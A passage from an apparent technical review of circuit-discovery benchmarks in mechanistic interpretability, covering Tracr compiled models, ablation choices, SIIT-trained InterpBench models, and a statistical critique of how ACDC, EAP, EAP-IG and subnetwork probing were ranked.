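where tᵢ(x) depends on the token and pᵢ is everything that stays the same from one input to the next, mainly the position. The head's weights W ignore the first part, so W zᵢ(x) = W pᵢ. Resample ablation replaces the signal with zᵢ(x′) = tᵢ(x′) + pᵢ, taken from another input x′. The head still receives W pᵢ, and nothing changes. Zero ablation replaces the whole signal with 0, and the head loses the positions.

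For the input x, a, c, x, all attention scores are equal without positions, so the head attends equally to the four tokens and the special start token. Two of these five are "x", so the output is 2/5 at every position instead of the correct 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Resampling positions from the input a, x, x, c leaves the output correct, but resampling the edge from the MLP layer gives the head the `is_x` values 0, 1, 1, 0 and changes the output to 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2.

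| Edge | What the receiving node uses | Needed under zero ablation? | Needed under resample ablation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input → first MLP layer | Tokens | Yes | Yes |
| First MLP layer → second-layer head | `is_x` | Yes | Yes |
| Second-layer head → output | `frac_prevs` | Yes | Yes |
| Input → second-layer head | Positions | Yes | No |

Conmy and colleagues' reference contained all four connections, which is correct for zero ablation. Their main experiments searched with resample ablation, for which only three are correct.

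In such a small graph, one disputed edge can lower a method's score a lot. With one head per layer and no division into queries, keys and values, the xproportion model has six nodes and 15 edges. A method could rank the three resample edges on top and correctly find that the other 12 have no effect. Against the four-edge reference, the position edge would then tie with all 11 edges outside the reference, and the method's AUROC would be 0.75 under the pessimistic rule, even though it made no mistake about the effects of resampling.

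The same problem is probably worse for list reversal. Among lists of the same length, the item at a given position always moves to the same new position. The model's routing therefore depends only on position and length, and only the edges that carry the items differ between inputs. A search with resample ablation should then find only a small part of the 15-edge reference, which would fit ACDC's score of 0.200.

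To test their explanation, Miller and colleagues kept the resample searches but scored them against the edges that resample ablation requires. They also changed subnetwork probing and HISP to score edges instead of nodes. After these changes, ACDC, subnetwork probing and HISP all recovered both circuits perfectly.

The second change also mattered. In the original tests with zero ablation, where the search already matched the reference, node subnetwork probing had an AUROC of 1.000 for nodes on both programs but only about 0.8 for edges. Converting nodes to edges therefore introduces error even when the ablation matches.

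In an appendix to the ACDC paper, Conmy and colleagues write that they randomised the position signals in the corrupted inputs, because ACDC otherwise missed the parts of the circuit that depend only on position. But if they had done this in the runs behind the table, resampling would have scrambled the positions, and the disputed edge would have mattered. The low scores make more sense if those runs left the positions unchanged. Either way, Miller and colleagues reproduced both the failure and the recovery in their own experiments.

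### Prompts alone don't define a correct circuit

Miller and colleagues conclude that a circuit can be optimal only relative to a set of prompts, an ablation and a metric. In xproportion, the choice of ablation determines whether working out the positions counts as part of the task. They apply the same reasoning to IOI. Zero ablation is suitable if the circuit should include whatever makes GPT-2 predict a name at all, and mean ablation if the question is how the model picks the right name once it is going to predict one.

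Even the type of ablation may not determine whether the disputed edge belongs in the circuit. Resample ablation depends on the corrupted inputs, and randomising their positions would put the edge back. Mean ablation could include or exclude the edge, depending on how the mean is taken. Wang and colleagues averaged signals separately at each token position, which would preserve the position signal in xproportion. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, averaged over all positions in their experiments on a trained model, which would destroy the position signal.

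The graph of a compiled model's program is its one correct circuit in the sense that it describes what the makers put into the model. The program uses `indices`, so this favours the larger reference. But a method that works by swapping signals between inputs can't detect a signal that never varies, so its omission of the position edge isn't evidence of a faulty search.

The perfect scores with zeros don't show that zero ablation is better in general. In a compiled model, a zero in a variable's directions means that the variable is absent, but zero has no such meaning in a trained model. Conmy and colleagues got the opposite result on language tasks. When they switched from resample to zero ablation, with KL divergence as the metric, ACDC's AUROC fell from 0.869 to 0.539 on IOI and from 0.982 to 0.906 on Docstring. Node subnetwork probing fell from 0.937 to 0.428 on Docstring. The reference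 circuits had been found with mean or resample ablation, so a mismatch in ablation method could explain the drops. Zeros may also do damage by pushing a trained model into states it never normally reaches, and we can't separate the two causes from these scores.

The choice of ablation also matters in larger, trained models. Mondorf and colleagues trained a transformer with about 58 million parameters to edit strings, for example by reversing them or swapping their first and last symbols. They then searched for the circuit behind each operation twice, once with mean ablation and once with zero ablation. For operations on a single string, the two searches found substantially different circuits. Seth and colleagues note that the choice of ablation can reverse the ranking of methods, so their library *CircuitKIT* reports several checks of a circuit instead of a single faithfulness score.

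### More perfect scores

In 2024, Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on the same two programs. They used zero ablation, following Conmy and colleagues, so their search matched the original references. Edge Pruning recovered both circuits exactly.

Edge Pruning needed separate tuning for each program. For xproportion, Bhaskar and colleagues trained the masks for 720 steps with a target of removing 92% of the edges. For reverse, they found it easy to prune too little or too much, so they trained for 6,000 steps with a deliberately unreachable target of 102%. The longer run still took less than five minutes. The need for tuning is a reason to be careful with the result. The correct circuit was known here, so it was obvious whether a setting had pruned too much, but a researcher studying an ordinary language model can't check against a known answer. ACDC didn't need that check here because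 it found the same circuit over a range of thresholds.

Mondorf and colleagues tested activation pruning, a method that works on individual neurons, here meaning the separate numbers in the outputs of attention and MLP layers. It learns masks much as subnetwork probing does, but its masks are deterministic. Each mask is the sigmoid of a learned number multiplied by a temperature, which rises during training until the mask is practically 0 or 1.

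Mondorf and colleagues compiled four programs for sequences of four tokens: copying a string, repeating its last symbol ("echo"), reversing it, and swapping its first and last symbols. The models had between one and six layers. They report that their method recovered every neuron in the compiled circuits and that the pruned models matched the originals' behaviour completely. They left the start token out of the comparison, and where a layer had an active neuron only at that token, they pruned the whole component. Here too, a perfect match depended on what they counted as part of the circuit.

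The compiled echo program gave the right answer only 42% of the time. The pruned model had the same accuracy, which is the correct result for a method meant to find what a model does rather than what it should do. The low accuracy also shows that a compiled model needs checking before anyone uses it as a reference, because Tracr guarantees a known structure but not that the program solves the intended task.

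### What a compiled model can still test

By the end of 2024, ACDC, subnetwork probing, HISP, Edge Pruning and activation pruning had all recovered compiled circuits perfectly under suitable conditions. Compiled models can no longer show which method is best, but they are still useful for catching basic errors. If a method fails on xproportion even when the ablations match and the scoring is by edge, something is wrong with the method or its code. Compiled models also help settle disputes about single edges. Miller and colleagues showed that the position edge was harmless to resample by looking up in the program what it carried, which nobody can do for the 1,041 edges of the IOI reference.

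For ACDC, a perfect score under matching ablations is close to guaranteed, because the reference consists of the edges whose ablation changes the output, and ACDC finds edges by the same test. HISP's success is a little more informative, because HISP estimates these effects from gradients. But xproportion makes the estimate easy. Under resample ablation the head's attention pattern stays fixed, so the head only takes averages. The effect of changing `is_x` is then exactly proportional to the change, which is the one case where a gradient gives the true effect.

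Compiled models lack most of what makes circuit discovery hard in trained ones. Gupta and colleagues point out that most of a Tracr model's weights and activations are zero and that it uses only a small part of its activations for the task. It also has no superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so several features must share directions. The researchers call this a threat to the validity of any evaluation based on Tracr models.

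In a compiled model, edges outside the circuit have no effect at all. This helps mainly with choosing a threshold, since even a tiny one separates those edges from the rest. In GPT-2 small, the measured effects of nodes inside and outside the IOI circuit overlap, so no threshold separates them completely. Compiled models also have no redundancy like the backup heads in IOI, because Tracr translates each operation into one component.

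Gupta and colleagues also measured how well Tracr models predict the behaviour of trained ones. For each of 11 tasks, they compared a Tracr model, a transformer trained in the ordinary way, and a transformer trained to follow the Tracr model's circuit. They ran ACDC on each at a range of thresholds, mean-ablated the nodes it excluded and recorded the remaining accuracy. The ordinary transformers' accuracies correlated less with those of the Tracr models than with those of the transformers trained to follow a circuit. The comparison used only one discovery method and one kind of ablation, but it supports the suspicion that success on Tracr models carries over poorly to ordinary transformers.

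From the start, Lindner and colleagues recommended treating tests on compiled models as a "minimum bar", because a tool could exploit the unusually tidy way these models store their variables. They also warned that a method might depend on properties of trained networks that compiled ones lack, and so could fail on a Tracr model but still work on a language model.

They tried to make the models more realistic by training a single matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions, while keeping all other weights fixed. The xproportion model went from 14 dimensions to 6 without losing accuracy. At 8 dimensions, the compression dropped the directions for tokens other than "x", which the task doesn't need, and let the position variables overlap, as they would in superposition. But as Gupta and colleagues note, this kind of compression doesn't change the model's structure, and components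 that were entirely zero stay zero.

Compression also weakened the guarantee that had made the models useful, which was that the compiler's labels described how they worked. A compressed model that sorts numbers reached nearly perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the variable for each token's target position. The compiled model used a separate direction for each possible position, while the compressed one seemed to have switched to a single number, so the labels no longer described exactly how it sorted. Gupta and colleagues therefore used the compiled programs, including 59 from a collection called TracrBench, only as templates, and trained new transformers to follow them.

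## How is a transformer trained to contain a chosen circuit?

Compiled models have known circuits but lack the realistic weights of ordinarily trained models, whose circuits are unknown. To get both a known circuit and realistic weights, Gupta and colleagues trained transformers by gradient descent while controlling which component did which part of the task. They adapted a method from *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), in which Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained networks to copy the internal structure of a simple program, originally to make the networks generalise better and easier to interpret.

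### Interchange intervention training

The method uses two models. The high-level model is a program, or something equally simple, with named variables. The low-level model is the neural network to be trained. An alignment assigns one or more components of the network to each variable.

An interchange intervention runs a model on one input, the base, but sets one variable to the value it has on another input, the source. In a neural network, this is resample ablation of a node. The same intervention on the high-level model gives the correct output to compare with. If a component of the network implements a variable of the high-level model, replacing either one's value with its value from the source should change the output in the same way.

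Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that should answer "true" only if both of its inputs are true. The high-level model has one variable for each input. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the network's two hidden units compute

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

and the network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. It gets all four possible inputs right. But suppose the base is (false, true), the source is (true, false), and we swap the first variable. The high-level model now has two true values, so its output is "true". The network has h₁ = 0.45 from the source and h₂ = 0.5 from the base. These add up to 0.95, so it answers "false". The network only works on ordinary inputs because each hidden unit carries a little of the other unit's input.

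Either of the two variables can be swapped for each of the 16 ordered pairs of inputs, which makes 32 possible swaps. The two models give the same output for 26 of them, so the network's interchange intervention accuracy is 81.25%, even though its ordinary accuracy is 100%.

Interchange Intervention Training (IIT) makes this disagreement part of the training loss:

IIT loss = sum over pairs (b, s) of Loss(IntInv(H, b, s, V), IntInv(L, b, s, Π(V)))

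Here H is the high-level model, L is the network, b is the base and s is the source. V is a variable of H, Π(V) is the set of components assigned to it, and IntInv is the output after the swap. Loss can be any ordinary measure of the difference between two outputs, such as cross-entropy. Gradient descent changes only the network. In the example, one training step made the two models agree on all 32 swaps.

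### What IIT leaves unchecked

IIT swaps only the components that have a variable assigned to them. A transformer usually has other components, and the loss doesn't stop them from taking part in the computation.

Gupta and colleagues show the problem with a network that should compute 3x + 2 and has three nodes, only one of which belongs to the circuit. Suppose the three nodes add the following to the output:

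- A, the assigned node, adds 3x.
- B adds x + 2.
- C adds −x.

The total is always 3x + 2, so the network's accuracy is perfect. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 4. Swapping A gives 12 + 3 − 1 = 14, which is what the program returns when its variable 3x is set to 12. The IIT loss is therefore zero. But B and C also affect the output, since swapping B changes it from 5 to 8 and swapping C changes it from 5 to 2. The constant 2, which is part of the task, is also stored in B, outside the supposed circuit.

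Geiger and colleagues claimed that if the IIT loss is zero, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network, as Beckers and Halpern defined the term in 2019. Rohan Gupta, the first author of *InterpBench*, argues in a later account of the project that their proof covers only interventions on assigned components, whereas the definition also covers the rest of the network. His counterexample is a network with two hidden units and zero IIT loss, in which changing the unassigned unit flips the answer.

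The problem also appeared in practice when Gupta and colleagues trained transformers with IIT on 16 tasks. Several nodes outside the intended circuits had large effects on the output. A benchmark built from these models would penalize a discovery method for finding nodes that the model uses.

### Strict training

Strict Interchange Intervention Training (SIIT) adds a penalty for this. It swaps a component U that has no variable assigned to it and requires the answer to stay the same:

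strictness loss = sum over pairs (b, s) of Loss(y_b, IntInv(L, b, s, U))

where y_b is the correct output for the base input. For each pair of inputs, or in practice each pair of batches, training then has three parts:

1. Choose a random variable of the high-level model, swap it in both models, and adjust the transformer's weights to bring its output closer to the high-level model's.
2. Choose a random unassigned component, swap it, and adjust the weights to bring the output closer to the correct answer for the base.
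3. Run the transformer on the base without any swap, and adjust the weights to bring the output closer to the correct answer.

In the 3x + 2 network, the second part penalises B and C because their values depend on x. The penalty disappears if B adds 2 on every input and C adds nothing. All three losses are then zero, but the 2 still comes from outside the circuit. Swapping can't reveal a constant because the replacement equals the original. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the unassigned components need to be constant only on inputs from the task.

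They also considered other remedies, such as blocking gradients outside the circuit or freezing the weights there, but none worked as well. The networks started from random weights and had narrow residual streams, so unused components may have kept adding noise to the directions that carried the signal. The strictness penalty made some of these components' outputs much smaller.

The penalty needs tuning because it competes with the IIT loss. With the other two losses weighted at 1, a strictness weight of 0.5 gave the best results in a test on four tasks. Lower weights left the unassigned nodes with more influence, and higher weights made the assigned nodes follow the program less closely. For the final models, Gupta and colleagues used weights from 0.4 to 10, depending on the task.

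### What InterpBench contains

InterpBench has 86 models, and 85 of them follow Tracr circuits. Gupta and colleagues generated 26 of the Tracr programs by prompting GPT-4 with examples and took the other 59 from a collection published in *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024). The last model follows a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

Thurnherr and Scheurer wanted to spare other researchers the work of writing RASP, an unusual language that is hard to learn. They chose 121 simple algorithms and asked GPT-4 to write a program for each. Only 49 of the programs were correct, so they wrote the other 72 by hand. To count as correct, a program had to match an ordinary Python function on 1,000 inputs, both as RASP code and after compilation. The check after compilation would catch errors like the one in the inaccurate echo model of Mondorf and colleagues.

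Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend the compiled models for testing interpretability methods but not for developing them, because their weights are so unlike those of trained models. They argue that a method that can interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret compiled ones. Lindner and colleagues had warned that this might not be true. Training new transformers on the same circuits avoids much of this dispute.

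In InterpBench, the Tracr model serves as the high-level model. Gupta and colleagues assigned each of its heads to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new transformer, and each MLP layer to the MLP layer in the same position. The new transformers have up to four heads per layer, while Tracr usually needs one or two, so some heads are outside the circuit. Each head is half as wide as in the Tracr model. The residual stream is as wide as a layer's heads combined, and the MLP layers are four times as wide as the residual stream. Training usually took one to eight hours on a single GPU.

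The IOI model has six layers with four heads each and a residual stream of 64 dimensions. Its circuit has three parts. The first finds the position of a repeated name, the second passes that name on, and the third raises the logits of all the other names. Gupta and colleagues assigned each part to an entire layer, so this assignment doesn't specify which head or heads in the layer implement it.

The planted circuits are small. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) describes the role of every component in 84 of them. These circuits have 163 components in total, 120 of which are MLP layers. The average circuit has 1.94 components and the largest has 10. Many of the tasks apply a function to each number separately, such as doubling it or taking its cosine. Tracr can compile such an operation into a single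 MLP layer, so the circuits for these tasks contain little more than one node.

The collection is also less varied than the number 86 suggests. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, examined the same 84 models because they wanted to train one network on some circuits and test it on others. They found that one released model was defective and that 48 had the same circuit as another model in their selection, which leaves about 35 different circuits. The duplicates are still separate models with different weights and tasks. But an average over all 86 gives a lot of weight to a few very simple graphs. (Both papers count 84 models from programs and two versions of IOI, whereas Gupta and colleagues count 85 and one. Case 19 appears in both of the benchmark's task lists, which may explain the difference.)

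The selection probably also favours circuits that are easy to plant. When Tan and colleagues applied SIIT to 30 more TracrBench programs, eight of the trained transformers passed, 21 failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs, and one program took too long to compile. Some of the failed models might have passed with more tuning, since Gupta and colleagues had adjusted the strictness weight for each task. Larger circuits are harder to plant. To train their own version of the IOI model for the MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues searched over training settings and then trained for 70 hours on an H100. Rohan Gupta later wrote that the approach doesn't scale, partly because a naive version needs exponentially many interventions.

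### The later change against backup behaviour

Gupta and colleagues validated the first 16 program-based models and the IOI model in detail. They used a modified procedure to train the 69 models they added later.

The original strictness loss swaps one unassigned component at a time. Suppose three unassigned heads carry copies of the same signal and a later layer uses the majority value. Swapping any one head doesn't change the output, so each appears unused even though the model relies on their shared signal. This redundancy resembles that of the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

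The new procedure selects each unassigned component with 50% probability and swaps all the selected components at once. With three unassigned heads, half of the draws include at least two, which is enough to overturn the majority. The procedure also sums the three losses and makes one weight update instead of three. This made training more stable, because separate updates pushed the weights toward three different minima in turn.

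The 16 main models were trained until they scored 100% on their validation data for both kinds of swap. Some of the later models scored slightly lower. For example, Case 7, which counts how often each token occurs, kept its answer in 99.62% of swaps outside the circuit. But the later models went through a harder kind of training than the 16 main models, which Gupta and colleagues used to compare discovery methods.

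### Do the nodes outside the circuit affect the answer?

Gupta and colleagues tested the labels of the 16 main models by ablating one node at a time and measuring how often the answer changed. Fourteen of the tasks are classification tasks, where only a different top answer counts as a change. Cases 3 and 4 are regression tasks, where the answer is a number and a change of 0.05 or more counts.

The results of resample ablation largely agree with the labels. In 14 of the 16 models, no node outside the circuit changed more than 1% of answers when ablated. The maximum was 4% in case 21 and 9% in case 3. Most nodes inside the circuits changed every answer when ablated. Mean ablation gave almost the same result for nodes outside the circuit, which is further evidence for the labels because training had used only resampling.

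One of the circuits, however, seems to include a node that has no effect. Case 8 copies its input unchanged, and the effects of its circuit nodes range from 0 to 1. The quartiles fit a circuit of two nodes, one decisive and one idle. Under resample ablation, there is no reason to keep the idle node. A method that left it out would lose points even though it was correct, much as ACDC did with the position edge in xproportion.

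Under zero ablation, some nodes outside the circuit do affect the model's answers. In case 4, which compares the fractions of opening and closing brackets so far, zeroing the median outside node changed 75% of answers, and zeroing the most important one changed all of them. In case 20, a spam detector, zeroing a single outside node changed up to 10% of answers, while zeroing nodes inside the circuit changed none. In at least seven of the 16 models, no outside node had any effect even under zero ablation.

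Constant contributions could explain most of this. In the 3x + 2 network after strict training, B adds 2 on every input. Resample and mean ablation both replace this 2 with another 2, but zero ablation lowers the output for x = 1 from 5 to 3. Gupta and colleagues found that most of the outside nodes with large zero-ablation effects varied little from input to input. They left open the role of the few that didn't fit this pattern, including the last MLP layer in case 11. They concede that the circuits may not be "entirely true", but point out that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

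So the label is a good reference for a search that uses resample or mean ablation, but a poor one for a search that uses zero ablation. In the ACDC paper, by contrast, the references for the compiled models matched zero ablation.

### Ablating everything outside the circuit at once

A circuit should also be able to do the task alone. Gupta and colleagues tested this by ablating all the nodes outside the circuit at once and counting how many answers stayed the same. The table compares some of these results with the effects of ablating single nodes.

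| Case and task | Largest effect of one outside node, resample | Largest effect of one outside node, zero | Accuracy with all outside nodes mean-ablated | Accuracy with all outside nodes zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3: fraction of "x" so far | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.0% | 13.1% |
| 4: opening minus closing brackets | 0.00 | 1.00 | 52.5% | 24.8% |
| 8: copy the input | 0.01 | 0.00 | 63.2% | 63.4% |
| 20: detect spam | 0.00 | 0.10 | 100% | 99.5% |
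| 21: extract unique tokens | 0.04 | 0.11 | 88.9% | 54.4% |
| 36: classify emojis by sentiment | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% | 100% |

The planted circuits in cases 20 and 36 pass the mean-ablation test perfectly. Among the 14 classification models, the median accuracy is about 90%, but three fall below 75%. Case 8 is the most puzzling of these because no single node outside the circuit matters under any of the three ablations, yet ablating all the outside nodes together makes more than a third of the answers wrong.

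The outside nodes must vary somewhat from input to input, because mean ablation would leave constant nodes unchanged and do no harm, unless Gupta and colleagues averaged over token positions as well as inputs. That would blur a signal that differs only by position. Ablating each node can be harmless on its own while the small effects add up. Alternatively, the nodes may compensate for one another when ablated singly, which the single-node training of these models couldn't prevent. Gupta and colleagues suggest a third cause, that ablating many nodes at once pushes the model into a state it never normally reaches. Resampling all the outside nodes together would help distinguish these explanations, because it would keep each node's values within the normal range.

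Case 3, which fell to 0%, is the same task as xproportion. Part of the reason for its low score is that a regression answer has to stay within 0.05 of the original, whereas a classifier only has to keep the same answer on top. Gupta and colleagues therefore repeated the test with looser tolerances:

| Tolerance | Answers counted as unchanged |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Close to 0% |
| 0.1 | 28.9% |
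| 0.25 | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 98.9% |

The circuit's answers are thus usually off by between 0.1 and 0.25. These errors are smaller than a score of 0% might imply, but they are large for a task whose outputs are fractions between 0 and 1. At a tolerance of 0.5, a model that always answered 0.5 would score 100%. The scores at looser tolerances therefore don't justify trusting the label for case 3. The case 3 model also needed the highest strictness weight, 10, and still had the most influential node outside the circuit under resampling, so its circuit was probably hard to plant.

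### Heads, not their parts

The discovery methods that Gupta and colleagues tested treat the query, key and value inputs of a head as separate nodes, whereas SIIT swaps the output of a whole head. SIIT therefore doesn't determine how the head produces that output. A model might pass information through the attention pattern, which depends on queries and keys, through the values that the head copies, or through both.

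As a result, there are no labels for which of its three inputs a head needs. When Gupta and colleagues scored the methods, they therefore counted a whole head as included if any part of it was in the discovered circuit, and they did the same for the reference circuit. This scoring doesn't penalize a method over a distinction that nobody planted, but it also can't credit a method for getting the distinction right.

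The edge labels are indirect too. The list of correct edges comes from the program's graph. SIIT never swaps the signal on a single edge, so training checks those edges only through the effect of node swaps on the final output.

### How realistic are the trained models?

Gupta and colleagues compared three kinds of planted model with transformers that they had trained in the ordinary way on the same tasks. They compared the weights for case 3 by drawing a histogram for each kind of model and measuring the KL divergence between histograms. They compared behaviour with the ACDC test that had already shown Tracr models to be poor stand-ins for ordinary ones, this time including IIT models and averaging the correlations over five tasks.

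| Model compared with an ordinary one | Divergence of weight histograms | Correlation of accuracies after ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| SIIT | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| IIT | 0.12 | 0.86 |

On both measures, SIIT models are much closer to ordinary transformers than Tracr models are. This addresses the most obvious objection to compiled models, that nearly all of their weights are zero. IIT models score best on both measures, even though they use nodes outside the planted circuit. Gupta and colleagues think this may be because IIT leaves those nodes unrestricted, as ordinary training does. If so, forcing the nodes to be idle, as SIIT does, makes the label more accurate but the model slightly less realistic. However, the differences between IIT and SIIT are small, and Gupta and colleagues draw no firm conclusions from them.

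A histogram shows how common each size of weight is but not how the weights are arranged. Shuffling the numbers in a matrix would destroy what it computes but leave its histogram unchanged. The comparison also covers just one task.

The correlation is more relevant to a benchmark because it involves an actual discovery method, but it's still a weak test. Raising ACDC's threshold removes more of any model and tends to lower its accuracy, so two models can have strongly correlated results without sharing a circuit. Gupta and colleagues also gave the SIIT models in this test the same architecture as the Tracr ones, to keep the number of edges equal. Those models lack the benchmark models' spare heads, which a discovery method has to tell apart from the circuit.

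Neither measure covers gradients, which is a serious omission for a benchmark that includes EAP and subnetwork probing, since both methods depend on them. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients were very small in the SIIT models, and they suspect the cause is training to 100% on both kinds of swap.

The models also differ from language models in ways that a comparison with equally small transformers can't show. Tan and colleagues note that the models inherit their lack of normalization layers from Tracr. In a typical transformer, normalization rescales the input to every component, so the effect of one signal depends on all the others. Each InterpBench model also performs only one task. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that this gives it too few features to show superposition, so the benchmark can't test whether a method works on models with superposition. A follow-up project has since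 trained models with several planted circuits that share an MLP layer.

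## Which methods recover the InterpBench circuits?

ACDC, EAP-IG and edge subnetwork probing performed best in the first comparison on InterpBench, with similar results. Node subnetwork probing did worse, and EAP was far behind. Gupta and colleagues ran these five methods on their 16 main models in 2024. InterpBench has since grown to 86 models, but this comparison covers only those 16.

Gupta and colleagues ran each method at many levels of strictness by varying the threshold for ACDC, the penalty strength for both versions of subnetwork probing, and the edge-score cut-off for EAP and EAP-IG. From these runs, they computed one edge AUROC per method for each of the 16 models.

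For each pair of methods, the paper tested whether the scores differed and measured the difference with the Vargha-Delaney effect size, which works like AUROC. For ACDC against EAP, the effect size is the chance that a randomly drawn one of ACDC's 16 scores is higher than a randomly drawn one of EAP's, with ties counting as half. It is 0.91, whereas 0.5 would mean that neither method tends to score higher. The paper calls an effect small above 0.56, medium above 0.64 and large above 0.71.

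The table lists the method with the higher scores first in each pair.

| Comparison | p-value | Effect size | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC over EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 | Large |
| ACDC over node subnetwork probing | 0.0004 | 0.742 | Large |
| ACDC over EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 | Below small |
| ACDC over edge subnetwork probing | 0.028 | 0.541 | Below small |
| EAP-IG over EAP | 0.0006 | 0.889 | Large |
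| Edge subnetwork probing over EAP | 0.00003 | 0.887 | Large |
| Node subnetwork probing over EAP | 0.0002 | 0.844 | Large |
| EAP-IG over node subnetwork probing | 0.001 | 0.684 | Medium |
| Edge over node subnetwork probing | 0.016 | 0.645 | Medium |
| EAP-IG over edge subnetwork probing | 0.308 | 0.514 | Below small |

Gupta and colleagues count any p-value below 0.05 as a significant difference. They conclude that ACDC is better than both versions of subnetwork probing and not significantly different from EAP-IG.

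### Does ACDC beat edge subnetwork probing?

The evidence that EAP is the weakest of the five is strong, but the evidence that ACDC beats edge subnetwork probing is not. An effect size of 0.541 is below the paper's own mark for a small effect. The p-value of 0.028 is also one of ten, and running more tests makes it more likely that at least one falls below 0.05 by chance. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so a p-value would have to be below 0.005. Six of the ten comparisons pass, but this one doesn't. (It would pass a looser correction, which tolerates a small share of false positives among the significant results.)

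The p-value is also surprisingly low for such a small effect. The paper reports using the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney U-test, which treats the two methods' scores as separate groups and ignores which model each score came from. With 16 scores per group and an effect size of 0.541, that test gives a p-value of about 0.7.

The published p-values fit a different test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two methods model by model. If two methods were equally good, each of the 16 differences would be equally likely to favour either one, which gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 equally likely patterns. When one method wins on every model, the two-sided p-value is 2/65,536, or about 0.00003, which is the published value for edge subnetwork probing against EAP. Four more published values match possible results of the exact version of this test to six decimal places. The other five fit the test's usual approximation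 if the methods tied on some models. This is an inference from the numbers, but it would explain why a tiny effect had a low p-value.

For example, suppose the 16 models range evenly from hard to easy, and one method beats another by 0.001 on each of them. The paired test gives a p-value of 0.00003 because the same method always wins. The effect size is only 0.53 because a random draw usually compares a hard model with an easy one, so the choice of method barely affects which score is higher. A paired test is sensible here because the models differ in difficulty, but it measures how consistent an advantage is, while the effect size measures how large it is relative to the differences between models.

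The result for ACDC and edge subnetwork probing is compatible with the two methods tying on six models and ACDC doing better on at least seven of the other ten. So ACDC probably has a fairly consistent but very small lead on these 16 models.

The paper also says that EAP-IG is "as good as ACDC" because the difference between them wasn't significant. But a test on 16 models can easily miss a real difference, so this result doesn't show that the two methods are equally good. The paper counts ACDC's lead over edge subnetwork probing as a real difference, even though its effect size (0.541) is slightly smaller than that of ACDC's lead over EAP-IG (0.555). These results don't justify any ranking among the top three.

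### Circuits with two edges

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine of the 16 planted circuits have only two edges, and the largest two have eight. This makes AUROC a coarse measure. If a method ranks one edge of a two-edge circuit first but gives the other the same bottom score as every edge outside the circuit, its AUROC is 0.75 instead of 1 under the usual rule for ties. Small circuits would also explain why methods tie so often, since several methods can find the same two edges.

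Case 33, one of these nine models, decides whether the length of each token is odd or even. Every method except EAP beat ACDC on it, reversing the overall ranking, and Gupta and colleagues left the reason to future work. The labeled circuit passes the single-node tests, since resampling any node inside it changed every answer and resampling any node outside it changed none. The circuit has only two edges, so one badly ranked edge could account for the whole result.

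The circuits were also usually harder for ACDC to recover in these trained models than in the Tracr models they came from. Its edge AUROC was equal or higher on the Tracr version in all but five cases, and its node AUROC was equal or higher in almost all. This supports the suspicion that compiled models are too easy a test. But the trained models also have spare heads, which give ACDC more edges to reject, so the drop could come partly from the larger graph rather than from more realistic weights. Gupta and colleagues made this comparison only for ACDC, so it's unclear whether the gradient-based methods' scores drop more or less.

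### How scoring choices can move the ranking

Node subnetwork probing masks nodes, so Gupta and colleagues, like Conmy and colleagues, counted every edge between the nodes it kept as part of its circuit. They call this a simplification that makes the comparison possible.

This rule penalises the method even when it finds exactly the right nodes. In the toy model, the best possible node mask includes two edges that are not in the reference, so the true positive rate is 4/4 and the false positive rate is 2/6. The area under a curve through this one point is 0.83.

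ACDC's published effect size is 0.742 against node subnetwork probing but only 0.541 against the edge version, which learns its masks in much the same way. Most of ACDC's apparent advantage over subnetwork probing therefore seems to come from comparing an edge method with a node method.

Filling in edges between surviving nodes may also explain a difference from earlier results. Gupta and colleagues note that subnetwork probing did about as well as ACDC in the 2023 tests. But Conmy and colleagues had built their IOI reference by filling in connections between heads too, so filling in edges lowers a method's score less against that reference than against the sparse graph of a compiled program.

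SIIT plants whole heads, so Gupta and colleagues counted a head as found if a method kept its query, key or value input. A method therefore gets full credit for finding a connection through the key even if the model uses only the query.

Merging can also hurt a method with noisy scores. Suppose each irrelevant signal has a 5% chance of passing the cut-off. An irrelevant edge into an MLP layer then has a 5% chance of entering the circuit, but an irrelevant edge into a head has three chances, which raises the probability to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Most of the planted components are MLP layers, and edges into them don't get these extra chances. A method that gives irrelevant edges a score of exactly zero doesn't have this problem.

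On classification tasks, ACDC and subnetwork probing use KL divergence, while EAP and EAP-IG use cross-entropy. This choice can change whether an edge appears to matter. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the right answer, so an edge that only moves probability between wrong answers has no effect on it. That edge does affect KL divergence, which compares the whole output distribution with the full model's.

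Unlike EAP, EAP-IG can use KL divergence, so running it with that loss, or running ACDC with cross-entropy, would show how much of the gap comes from the loss. The very small gradients that Gupta and colleagues noticed in these models may also have worsened the results of EAP and subnetwork probing.

### The same five methods on other models

Tan and colleagues reran all five methods in 2026 and got a different ranking. They used 15 InterpBench models and one they trained themselves from a TracrBench program, chosen so that no two of the 16 shared a circuit or had closely related programs. The median graph had 262 edges, and the largest had 1,520.

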